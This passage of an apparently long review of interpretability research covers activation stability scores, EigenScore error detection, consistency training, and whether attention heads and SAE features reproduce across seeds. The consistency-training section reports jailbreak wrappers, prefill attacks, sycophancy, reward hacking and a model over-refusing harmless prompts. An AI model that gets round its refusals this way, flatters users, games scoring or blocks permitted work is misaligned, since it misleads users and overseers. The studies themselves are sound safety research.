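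A mean of 0.600 and a standard deviation of 0.200 are exactly what 100 scores of 1 and 400 scores of 0.5 would give. Other numbers in the paper also suggest a fixed value of 0.5. In one analysis, Sahoo and colleagues combined stability with two other scores, then repeated the analysis without stability. The combined score's correlation with correctness was −0.3146 both times, as it would be if stability were the same for every problem. The averages in that analysis imply a stability of 0.50 if the remaining weights were rescaled to sum to 1. An appendix table classifies all 500 answers as unstable, 305 of them correct and 195 wrong.

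One possible explanation is that the program recorded 0.5 whenever it had no usable second run. The paper doesn't mention such a default, so this is a guess. If it is right, the four groups have nothing to do with how the model reasoned. The paper also doesn't make clear what differs between its two forward passes.

The combined score, called fidelity, has a similar problem. It reportedly averaged 0.79 for correct answers and 0.56 for wrong ones, yet had a correlation of −0.21 with correctness. These results contradict each other, because a higher average for correct answers always gives a positive correlation. The paper attributes the discrepancy to a classification threshold, but this correlation doesn't use one. Given the reported standard deviation of 0.0915, a correlation of −0.21 implies that correct answers averaged about 0.04 lower than wrong ones.

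A negative correlation between fidelity and correctness would be easy to explain. One component of fidelity compares the number of steps a problem requires with the number of layers in which activation length changes sharply. A change counts as sharp if it is in the top quarter of all changes, so the number of such layers is always seven. A seven-step problem therefore gets a perfect 1 on this component, while a two-step problem gets 0.46. Most longer problems score higher, and the model also got longer problems wrong more often (a correlation of −0.27 between steps and correctness).

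The largest changes in activation length came in layers 20 to 28, which Sahoo and colleagues call key reasoning layers. But when they added noise to one layer at a time on 50 problems, noise in layers 6 to 9 did the most harm. They interpret this to mean that the middle layers do the critical reasoning and the late layers amplify and refine it. Noise in an early layer also has more layers left to disrupt, which could contribute to the pattern. In either case, the size of the changes did not show which layers the answer depended on.

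Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they used only 6% of GSM8K and one model family, that their metrics have no formal theoretical basis, and that adding noise is a coarse way to find important layers. These mostly limit how far the results generalise. The inconsistencies are more serious because they leave it unclear what the stability score measured.

### Agents that settle early

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) provides better evidence about what similar activations indicate. Mehta and Datta studied agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as a search engine. They had an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each. At each step, they compared the last token's hidden states across a question's ten runs by averaging the cosine similarity of all pairs.

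Mehta and Datta measured behaviour mainly by how much the number of steps varied between runs (the standard deviation divided by the mean). At step 4, in layer 40, questions with more similar hidden states had less variable runs (r = −0.35), which accounts for about 12% of the variance. They searched 55 combinations of step and layer to find this result, but it remained significant after they corrected for the search. They found the same relationship in two other models, with correlations at step 4 of −0.65 for Qwen-2.5-72B and −0.36 for Phi-3-Medium, though the layer with the strongest correlation differed between models.

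Shared evidence explains much of the relationship between hidden-state similarity and variability. Two runs that retrieve the same documents process similar text afterwards, so their hidden states and behaviour are likely to be similar. Mehta and Datta found that word overlap between the retrieved texts predicted variability better than hidden-state similarity did (r = −0.63). After they controlled for this overlap, hidden-state similarity had no significant relationship with variability (r = 0.09).

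Similarity didn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones either. It averaged 0.903 for the 62 questions that the agent almost always answered correctly, and 0.932 for 21 questions on which it mostly repeated one wrong answer. The difference was not statistically significant. On the harder half of the questions, similarity didn't even correlate with variability (r = −0.02).

The comparison of correct and wrong answers has a weakness, because the model may have answered some of the 21 "wrong" questions correctly. The comparison appears to use a strict text match, which gave an accuracy of 70%. In a later experiment with a more lenient match, the same model scored 92% on 100 HotpotQA questions, and only four were consistently wrong.

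In that experiment, Mehta and Datta let the agent complete three steps and then added a short text to the prompt. One version told the agent to commit to a strategy and not change it. The other was filler of the same length.

| Text added after step 3 | Similarity at step 4 | Variability in steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

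The filler made hidden states more similar, presumably because every run now contained the same extra text, but it did not make behaviour less variable. With the instruction to commit, runs varied 28% less than with the filler. The reduction compared with adding nothing was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy did not improve, and the model still gave wrong answers to the four questions it had consistently got wrong.

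Hidden states from three unfinished runs predicted whether an agent's runs on a question would vary, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Mehta and Datta suggest using this to decide which questions need more samples or more evidence. They want a separate correctness check before a run is stopped early because it has settled. They can't show from their data that an agent settled too soon, because they never observed one ignoring evidence that should have changed its conclusion.

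### EigenScore and repeated errors

Other researchers have used activations from several sampled continuations to detect errors directly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, assumed that a model gives similar answers when it knows the answer and varied ones when it is making something up. They sampled ten answers to each question and took the hidden state at each answer's last token in a middle layer. They centred each vector by subtracting the mean of its own coordinates, then put the dot products of all pairs in a ten-by-ten matrix. EigenScore is the average logarithm of this matrix's eigenvalues:

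$$E = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \lambda_i$$

$K$ is the number of answers and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues, which measure how far the vectors extend in independent directions. Adding 0.001 to the matrix's diagonal keeps every eigenvalue above zero. If all the answers are the same, the vectors point the same way and only one eigenvalue is large. Varied answers produce several large eigenvalues and a higher score, which the method treats as a sign of error.

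When asked who has won the most Stanley Cups, the language model LLaMA-7B answered the Detroit Red Wings in every sample. The correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. One eigenvalue was 5.2 and the other nine were 0.001, so with base-10 logarithms the score was (0.72 − 27)/10, or −2.63. When asked which princes chose the Holy Roman emperor, the model correctly answered "electors" every time, and the score was again −2.63. Both scores are well below the threshold of −1.74, so the method accepted both answers.

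EigenScore did catch an error about where the body absorbs iron. The sampled answers included the liver, the small intestine and fatty tissue, and the score was −1.40. EigenScore can detect errors like this one, where the model's answers vary, but no measure of spread can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one if the model gives the same answer every time.

EigenScore's 2024 results were good for a method that needs no training. With LLaMA-7B, it had an AUROC of 0.804 on CoQA and 0.815 on SQuAD, two datasets of questions about a given passage. Comparing the wording of the sampled answers gave about 0.75 on both. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, EigenScore reached 0.827, slightly below the 0.836 for perplexity, which is based on the token probabilities of a single answer.

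Chen and colleagues also compared EigenScore with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.712 and semantic entropy had 0.649. However, they took the semantic entropy figure from another paper, and EigenScore's 0.712 is far below its 0.804 in their main test. These models are several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

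Researchers tried to reduce repeated errors by clipping each unit's most extreme activations, which they associated with overconfidence. This raised the AUROC of the methods they tested by at most 1.8 percentage points.

Repeated errors may matter more in larger models because they make up a larger share of all errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors which vary between samples become much rarer as models grow, while errors that a model repeats every time stay as common or become more common. All four types of detector tested performed poorly on these repeated errors. Adding hidden states from a second model improved detection considerably, because different models often repeat different errors.

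### Training a model to have consistent activations

Researchers can train for consistency as well as measure it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues paired each clean prompt with a "wrapped" version that contained the same request plus text the model should ignore. To study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, they added a statement that the user preferred a wrong answer. To study jailbreaks, they wrapped harmful requests in text designed to get around a model's refusals, such as a role-play.

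Activation consistency training (ACT) makes the hidden states for the wrapped prompt resemble those for the clean one. It minimises the squared distance

$$\bigl\| h_{\ell,t}(\text{wrapped}) - h_{\ell,t}(\text{clean}) \bigr\|^2$$

averaged over layers $\ell$ and token positions $t$. The clean hidden states come from the model before training and stay fixed. Irpan and colleagues compared only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

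They compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier method that works on outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, then learns to give the same answer to the wrapped one. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions on which models chose the user's wrong answer, and the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Sycophancy: before | ACT | BCT | Jailbreaks: before | ACT | BCT |
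|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1 | 36.0 | 38.3 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6 | 17.6 | 20.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9 | 26.7 | 26.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2 | 19.9 | 20.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0 | 13.3 | 10.8 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally in the Gemma models, but BCT was much better at preventing jailbreaks. BCT also made models refuse more harmless requests. On one set of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, Gemini answered 98% before training, 95% after ACT and 73% after BCT.

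*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to other parts of the model. MLP consistency training matches the activations inside the feedforward networks, using cosine similarity. Attention consistency training matches each head's attention weights, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two rows, which is stricter than matching attention entropy alone.

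Both new methods reduced sycophancy more than BCT did. On a measure of bias where the untrained model scores 1, attention consistency training averaged 0.019 over five models and MLP consistency training averaged 0.19. Attention consistency training also had the largest average effect on jailbreaks, but its lead over ACT was within the margin of error.

The effect of BCT on jailbreaks varied across studies. In one of Gautam and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 27B complied with 51% of ClearHarm requests after BCT on jailbreak data, compared with 49% before training. Irpan and colleagues had reduced the rate to 11% in the same model.

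Matching activations can't work against a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here's a tutorial". Gautam, Shah and colleagues explain in a LessWrong post that these words come after the prompt, so the prompt's activations are the same with or without them. Matching those activations therefore teaches the model nothing. BCT trains the model on the answer itself and reduced the success rate of these attacks to zero.

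Greater consistency can also make behaviour worse. Gemma models produce text that resembles distress after a user repeatedly rejects their answers. BCT almost eliminated this in Gemma 3 27B, but the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

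Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately trained models to misbehave and then applied ACT. ACT reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by an average of 55.2 percentage points. But it increased sycophancy by 18.8 points, and sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models, which were already sycophantic and so produced bad training examples for themselves. This explanation fits BCT better than ACT, because ACT matches activations on the prompt, not the answers, and the clean prompt in Africa and Mani's example contains no opinion to agree with. Irpan and colleagues also warn that training can make a model consistently unsafe. For their jailbreak training, they kept only harmful requests that the model already refused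 when the prompt was clean.

### Similar behaviour with different activations

Before training, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B comes from differences between the clean and wrapped activations, as the success of ACT might suggest. They overwrote the wrapped prompt's activations with the clean prompt's in every layer and at every prompt position. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Patching only layer 20 gave 65%. Changing the activations therefore changes the behaviour, but overwriting all of them is almost the same as giving the model the clean prompt, so it doesn't locate the cause.

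Similar activations aren't necessary for reducing sycophancy either. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, sycophancy fell but the distance between the model's activations on clean and wrapped prompts grew. ACT reduced that distance without bringing the model's outputs much closer to BCT's target answers. The two methods reached similar sycophancy rates by changing the model in different ways.

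Gautam and colleagues examined these changes in another Gemma 3 4B experiment. Training on hidden states, feedforward activations or attention weights shifted the residual stream in similar directions, while BCT shifted it in a different one. They then copied a single middle-layer activation from a trained model into the original model, using prompts on which the trained model was correct and the original had followed the user's wrong suggestion. This recovered 78% of the improvement.

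The patching result is causal evidence that much of the correction passes through that point in the residual stream. It doesn't show which heads and feedforward networks produce the correction, or how the original model turns a user's suggestion into a wrong answer. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a complete causal mechanism and that the pattern may not hold for other threats or model families.

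## Do separately trained models develop the same activations?

Most interpretability studies examine a single trained model, so a mechanism they find could depend on that model's random seed. The universality hypothesis is that models trained on similar tasks learn the same or similar features and mechanisms, in which case the mechanism would usually appear with other seeds too.

Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data about one disease. If a group of components seems to explain the model's diagnoses but doesn't reappear when the model is retrained, the group may have nothing to do with the biology of the disease. Similarly, a safety monitor built around particular attention heads may stop working after the developer retrains the model.

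In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained recurrent and convolutional text classifiers with ten seeds each, using many of the same datasets as Jain and Wallace. Accuracy barely changed from seed to seed, but on average 40–60% of the words ranked most important differed. In one example, two models confidently gave the same correct answer while attending to completely different words. The models still agreed more than chance would predict, since at least 80% of the words would have differed if each model's top fifth had been chosen at random.

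### Attention heads in 1,210 small models

Bali and colleagues tested whether separately trained GPT-style transformers develop the same attention heads. They used 26 architectures with 2 to 12 layers, half of them trained with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. They trained each of the 24 smaller architectures 50 times and each of the two versions of GPT-2-small (12 layers, 124 million parameters) 5 times. They then ran every trained model on the same 100 prompts and matched each head to the most similar head in the same layer of another training run of the same architecture, using the cosine between attention matrices.

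In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, then rose towards the last. The other 8-layer and 12-layer models were also least stable near the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Stability fell sharply when prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, though the baseline cosine similarity also falls as prompts get longer.

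Allowing heads to match partners in any layer raised scores only slightly. Most heads still matched a head at a similar depth, but middle-layer heads often had their best match in a neighbouring layer. Some heads that seem to be missing from a retrained model may therefore have formed one layer earlier or later.

Weight decay made heads clearly more stable in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all models without feedforward networks. It hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Bali and colleagues had suspected that large weights cause instability, because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 architectures with more than two layers, but ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. In the eight two-layer architectures the correlation is meaningless, since two points always give 1 or −1.

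### What else can raise a stability score

Part of this pattern could arise even if heads in different refits did not do the same job. One reason is that choosing the best partner for each head raises the similarity score, and raises it more when there are more candidates. If a head's similarity to unrelated heads averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 8 candidates would score 0.64 on average, the best of 16 would score 0.68 and the best of 64 would score 0.73. This may be why the gap between layers was slightly smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in those with 8.

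Redundancy within a layer also affects the score, because when all the heads in a layer have similar attention patterns, a head will match nearly any partner well. Bali and colleagues found that heads within the same model were most similar in the early and late layers and least similar in the middle, the same curve as for stability. A more informative score would measure how much better a head matches its best partner in a refit than it matches the other heads in its own layer.

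Weight decay could raise the cosine by making attention more diffuse, since smaller query weights tend to shrink attention scores. If two heads each favour a different token out of ten, with a score of 4 for the favoured token and 0 for the others, the cosine between their attention rows is 0.04. Halving the scores raises it to 0.36, and halving them again raises it to 0.82, although the heads still favour different tokens. Reporting attention entropy alongside stability would help separate this effect from a real gain in reproducibility.

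### Are unstable heads important?

To test whether unstable heads do anything useful, Bali and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the 100 prompts. Within each layer, they correlated this drop in performance with the head's stability. The correlations tended to become more negative with depth, which means that in later layers, removing an unstable head did relatively more harm than removing a stable one.

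This is weak evidence. Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and with 8 heads in a layer, a correlation must be beyond ±0.71 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. They make the claim about deeper layers in general in the abstract, but limit it to "some deeper layers" in a plain-language summary for the conference ICML.

Attention sinks might explain the trend. Heads that share a sink count as very stable, but if they are idle, removing them changes little. Unstable heads would then look important mainly because some of the stable heads are idle. Repeating the analysis without heads that have very small outputs would test this.

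Bali and colleagues also conclude that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads that feed into it, and suggest that this helps explain why refits give similar outputs. But they scored the residual stream with CKA and the heads with a best-partner cosine. These measures have different baselines, so their scores cannot be compared directly.

The CKA values may also be inflated. The residual stream of the smaller models has 512 coordinates, and with one vector for each of 100 prompts, even unrelated random activations would have a linear CKA of about 0.84. The study used a radial kernel instead, but this does not remove the inflation. Comparing the heads' outputs and the residual stream with debiased CKA would be fairer. Until then, it is plausible but unproven that the stream is more reproducible.

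### Refits also behave differently

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that separately trained models contain the same information. It combines 45 newly trained language models with five existing ones, for ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

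Probes trained to read seven kinds of linguistic information from the hidden states, such as parts of speech and sentiment, gave similar results for all seeds within each model size and improved at about the same points in training. However, a probe learns its own directions for each model, so it can succeed on two separately trained models even if they store the same information along different directions and use different heads to write it.

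Separately trained models often gave different answers, too. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If a question has four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same one 62.5% of the time. Average accuracy was much more consistent. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were at the largest model size and had sudden spikes in their loss.

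*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used five of the seeds to compare the models' next-token probabilities throughout training. The models first became more alike, as they all learned how common each word is. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, they grew apart as they began to use context, even though all of their predictions were improving. After that, the larger models slowly converged, while the smallest models ended up about as different from each other as they were at the start.

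At the end of training, the refits' predictions agreed most for frequent words and for function words such as "the". For rare words, they differed more than before training began. Refits of small models therefore compute somewhat different functions, which may explain some of the differences between their heads. The models that Bali and colleagues trained were also small, and heads might be more reproducible in larger models, if they follow the same trend with size as outputs do.

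### Neurons and features

Individual neurons, the units inside a feedforward network, are much less reproducible than probe results. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, correlated the neurons of five separately trained GPT-2 models over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a counterpart in the other models. Those neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and some had identifiable functions, such as switching off an attention head or making the next-token prediction more or less certain. The information in the remaining neurons may still be present in the other models, spread over several neurons.

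Many researchers therefore study features instead of neurons, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks trained on a model's activations. An SAE's encoder determines which features in its dictionary are active and how strongly, and its decoder adds up their directions to reconstruct the activation.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same language model and text, changing only the SAE's random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. Two SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two much larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Many of these features had good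 interpretations, so a feature can be interpretable without being reproducible across seeds.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) repeated the test with 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time. The paper calls a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

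*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes that models build their representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. In two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had matches in every larger SAE tested, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different texts shared 26–59% of their features. The directions found by principal component analysis, which looks for the greatest variance, overlapped by at most 15%.

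| Unit | What differed between runs | Test for a match | Share that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 neurons | Seed of the language model | Consistently active on the same inputs | 1–5% |
| Pythia-160M features | Seed of the SAE | Encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B features | Seed of the SAE | Encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 30% |
| GPT-2 features | Seed of the SAE | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in 95% of other SAEs | 52% |
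| Features of two embedding models | Text used to train the SAE | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 26–59% |

Only the first row compares separately trained language models. The other rows keep the model fixed and retrain the SAE, so they measure how reproducible the SAE is. Retraining the language model could produce larger differences.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. For GPT-2, the best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.14. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so two "shared" features can still point in noticeably different directions. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In tests by Gerasimov and colleagues, an older design had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

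Unstable features mattered little. They made up 10% of the GPT-2 features and responded mostly to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a larger number chosen because unstable features are active less often. This result is the opposite of what Bali and colleagues report for heads in deeper layers, and is better supported.

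As a group, though, the unstable features covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe a plane equally well, and the seed affects which set an SAE learns. Matching features one by one can therefore underestimate how much two runs have in common.

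Testing whether features are reproducible can also expose those that only look meaningful. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well, even though the model had learned nothing.

### Similar representations, different reasoning

Comparing model families tests a broader form of universality, because the models differ in architecture and training data as well as seed. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems from four benchmarks covering maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They recorded the hidden states at the last token of each question, then calculated CKA for pairs of models. Most results come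 from 14 of the models, which form 91 pairs.

They classified problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. They also split each model's layers into an early and a late group at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly.

| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems (0–4 models correct) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (10–14 models correct) | 0.830 |
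| Layers before the split | 0.875 |
| Layers after the split | 0.274 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Models with random weights | 0.864 |

Usama and Chang conclude that separately trained models represent problems similarly but solve them differently. For example, two models might both represent 17 × 6 as similar to 17 × 8 and store the two numbers in each problem. One could then multiply the tens and units separately, while the other retrieves a memorised product. CKA only compares how the problems relate to one another, so it could still be close to 1 between the two models at the end of the question.

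The study doesn't identify the method that any model used, so the difference in reasoning is an inference from the low CKA in later layers. CKA averages 0.274 in the layers after the split, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.944 the paper reports for middle layers and the 0.917 for deep ones, since most layers after the split should be middle or deep.

Models were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones mainly in two of the four benchmarks, science questions and misconceptions, where CKA was 0.110 and 0.084 higher. For common sense it was only 0.007 higher, and in maths the pattern was reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest the maths result arose because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

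The absolute CKA values are probably inflated, because each group had only about 200 problems and each hidden state had well over a thousand coordinates. But inflation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the two groups were of similar size and a nearest-neighbour similarity score was also higher on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584).

Usama and Chang tried to explain the gap using attention entropy. In six models, they averaged it over all heads and layers and correlated it with the number of models that solved each problem. The correlations ranged from −0.41 to −0.48, so attention tended to be more diffuse on harder problems. They propose that a head with diffuse attention roughly averages its input, which leaves less room for models to differ, while a focused head does something more specific to each model.

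The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge. They used raw entropy, which tends to be higher for longer prompts, and took the problems from benchmarks that differ in both length and difficulty. If the correlation remained after controlling for length, it would support the idea that question difficulty causes both diffuse attention and wrong answers.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models share information about correctness. A probe trained on one model's hidden states predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model would answer correctly, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the probe's directions from the hidden states changed 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. They interpret this as shared information that the models barely use. But a signal that a problem is easy can predict a correct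 answer without containing any part of the answer, so removing the signal shouldn't change many answers.

Models with random weights had a higher CKA than trained models, which shows that architecture alone can make models similar. Cárdenas Piepereit's comparison of two models also found a higher CKA with random weights, but the nearest-neighbour score was higher after training. In the new study, random models had the higher nearest-neighbour score too (0.592 against 0.435), so whether training raises or lowers this score depends on the models and inputs.

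In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) measured how much language models agree on each individual input. They rotated several models' representations into a shared space, then calculated how similar the vectors were for each sentence. All the sentences had six words, so they differed little in length. Models agreed more on more predictable sentences, with a correlation of 0.19 after controlling for other properties such as word frequency. The sentences they agreed on most described everyday scenes, while those they agreed on least included technical statements and fragments of web pages.

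Agreement was thus higher on ordinary inputs, whereas Usama and Chang found it higher on hard ones. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the predictability of a sentence is different from the difficulty of a problem. But if unusual sentences make models' representations less alike, diffuse attention on difficult inputs can't be a general explanation for similarity between models. Saha and colleagues also found that the sentences on which trained models agreed were only weakly related to those on which untrained models agreed, so training affects which inputs different models represent similarly.

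## What further tests does a claim about mechanism need?

Suppose a researcher finds an attention head with low entropy, finds a close match for it in every refit of the model, and concludes that the head retrieves the answer. Attention entropy can show that the head is focused, and activation consistency can help show that it recurs across refits, but neither metric measures whether the head retrieves anything.

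A model should continue the prompt "The jam is in the blue box and the tea is in the red box. The jam is in the" with "blue". If the claim is true, the head attends from the last position to "blue" and copies information about it to that position, which makes "blue" a more likely continuation. But the head would also have low entropy if it were idle, if it always attended to the sixth word, or if it copied something that the rest of the model doesn't use.

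### Comparison with an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, so it picked out brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and recommends repeating each analysis on a network with random weights. Such a network has not learned to retrieve anything, so a finding that also appears there is not evidence of retrieval.

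Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They compared trained Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three random versions of each. The first had the model's weights from before training. In the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and the other randomized them too. As a further control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of every embedding.

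Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens, and 100 of its features were sampled. A large Llama model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a text had activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the AUROCs for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control's AUROC was near 0.5. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

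Features from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers", while those from trained models responded to more varied words in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs find something real in trained models, but not that they find nothing real. They tested SAE features, so their result doesn't show whether attention entropy or activation consistency can separate trained models from random ones.

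Attention entropy needs the same control, because low entropy doesn't always come from training. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) shows that attention can already be highly concentrated in an untrained transformer if the initial variance exceeds a critical value. *S³* reports that attention entropy in Pythia-1.4B, measured on ten fixed texts, fell only during about the first 2% of training steps. An early checkpoint is therefore a stricter comparison than an untrained model. If the head is already focused at that checkpoint but the model can't yet answer the question, the head's focus is not enough for retrieval.

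The claim that the head recurs needs the same comparison with untrained refits. If the trained refits score higher, training has added something, but not necessarily retrieval. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, describes random-weight models as testing only whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout.

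### Prompts that differ in one respect

Length, position, word frequency and difficulty can all produce attention that looks like retrieval. Rearranging the jam prompt controls for most of them. Swapping the two colours keeps the length and words the same but changes the answer to "red". If the head then attends to "red", it doesn't simply favour "blue", for example because that word is rarer.

The answer is still the sixth word, so a head that always attends to that position would pass this test. Mentioning the tea first moves the answer, which rules out attention to a fixed position. Asking for the tea's location rules out a head that ignores the question. Adding an unrelated sentence tests the effect of length. If the head's attention then spreads over the whole text, its low entropy was a property of short prompts.

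To control for difficulty, researchers can group prompts by how often the model answers them correctly and compare the head's behaviour within each group. If a head attends to the answer only on easy prompts, it may not be the reason the model gets them right.

Entropy ignores which token has the weight, so these controls require the attention weights themselves.

### Ablating the head

If the head passes these controls, it attends to the answer, and ablation can test whether the model needs the head. Entropy is a poor guide to whether it does. In the first layer of the model studied in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, two of the three heads had almost the same normalised entropy, about 0.22. On a multiplication task, ablating one of them changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, while ablating the other had almost no effect. The first change was about five times as large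 as the change from ablating any head with a different index, in any layer.

An ablation can also be implemented incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited a program for switching off single heads in GPT-2 small. The program zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed all the heads. The correct method zeroes the head's output before that matrix is applied. The two methods' estimates of each head's importance had a correlation of only 0.057 across all 144 heads, and their top five heads did not overlap.

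In Huang's main task, the model had to complete a repeated sequence of four words. GPT-2 did this correctly 99.5% of the time, and ablation can make a model much less confident without changing its top answer, so Huang measured the log-probability of the correct word. Huang used half of the examples to choose the five most important heads and the other half to test them. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts the word's probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 nats for other heads from the same layers.

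This result shows that the five heads affect performance on the task, but not that they do the copying. Ablating them also harmed arithmetic, and the extra harm to copying was not reliably larger than when random heads were ablated (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where they may supply information that many later components use. The missing word was always the fourth in the sequence, so the task can't distinguish matching by content from attending to a fixed position.

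When ablation has no effect, the explanation can be equally unclear. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the heads of Geneformer, a transformer for gene activity data, by how well their attention matched known regulatory relations between genes. Making the top heads' attention uniform left the AUROC for predicting the effects of disturbing a gene at about 0.70. The paper attributes this to redundancy in the network. But removing the output of one or three feedforward layers also left the score at exactly 0.704, so the test may be too insensitive to detect damage.

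### Backup heads and unnatural activations

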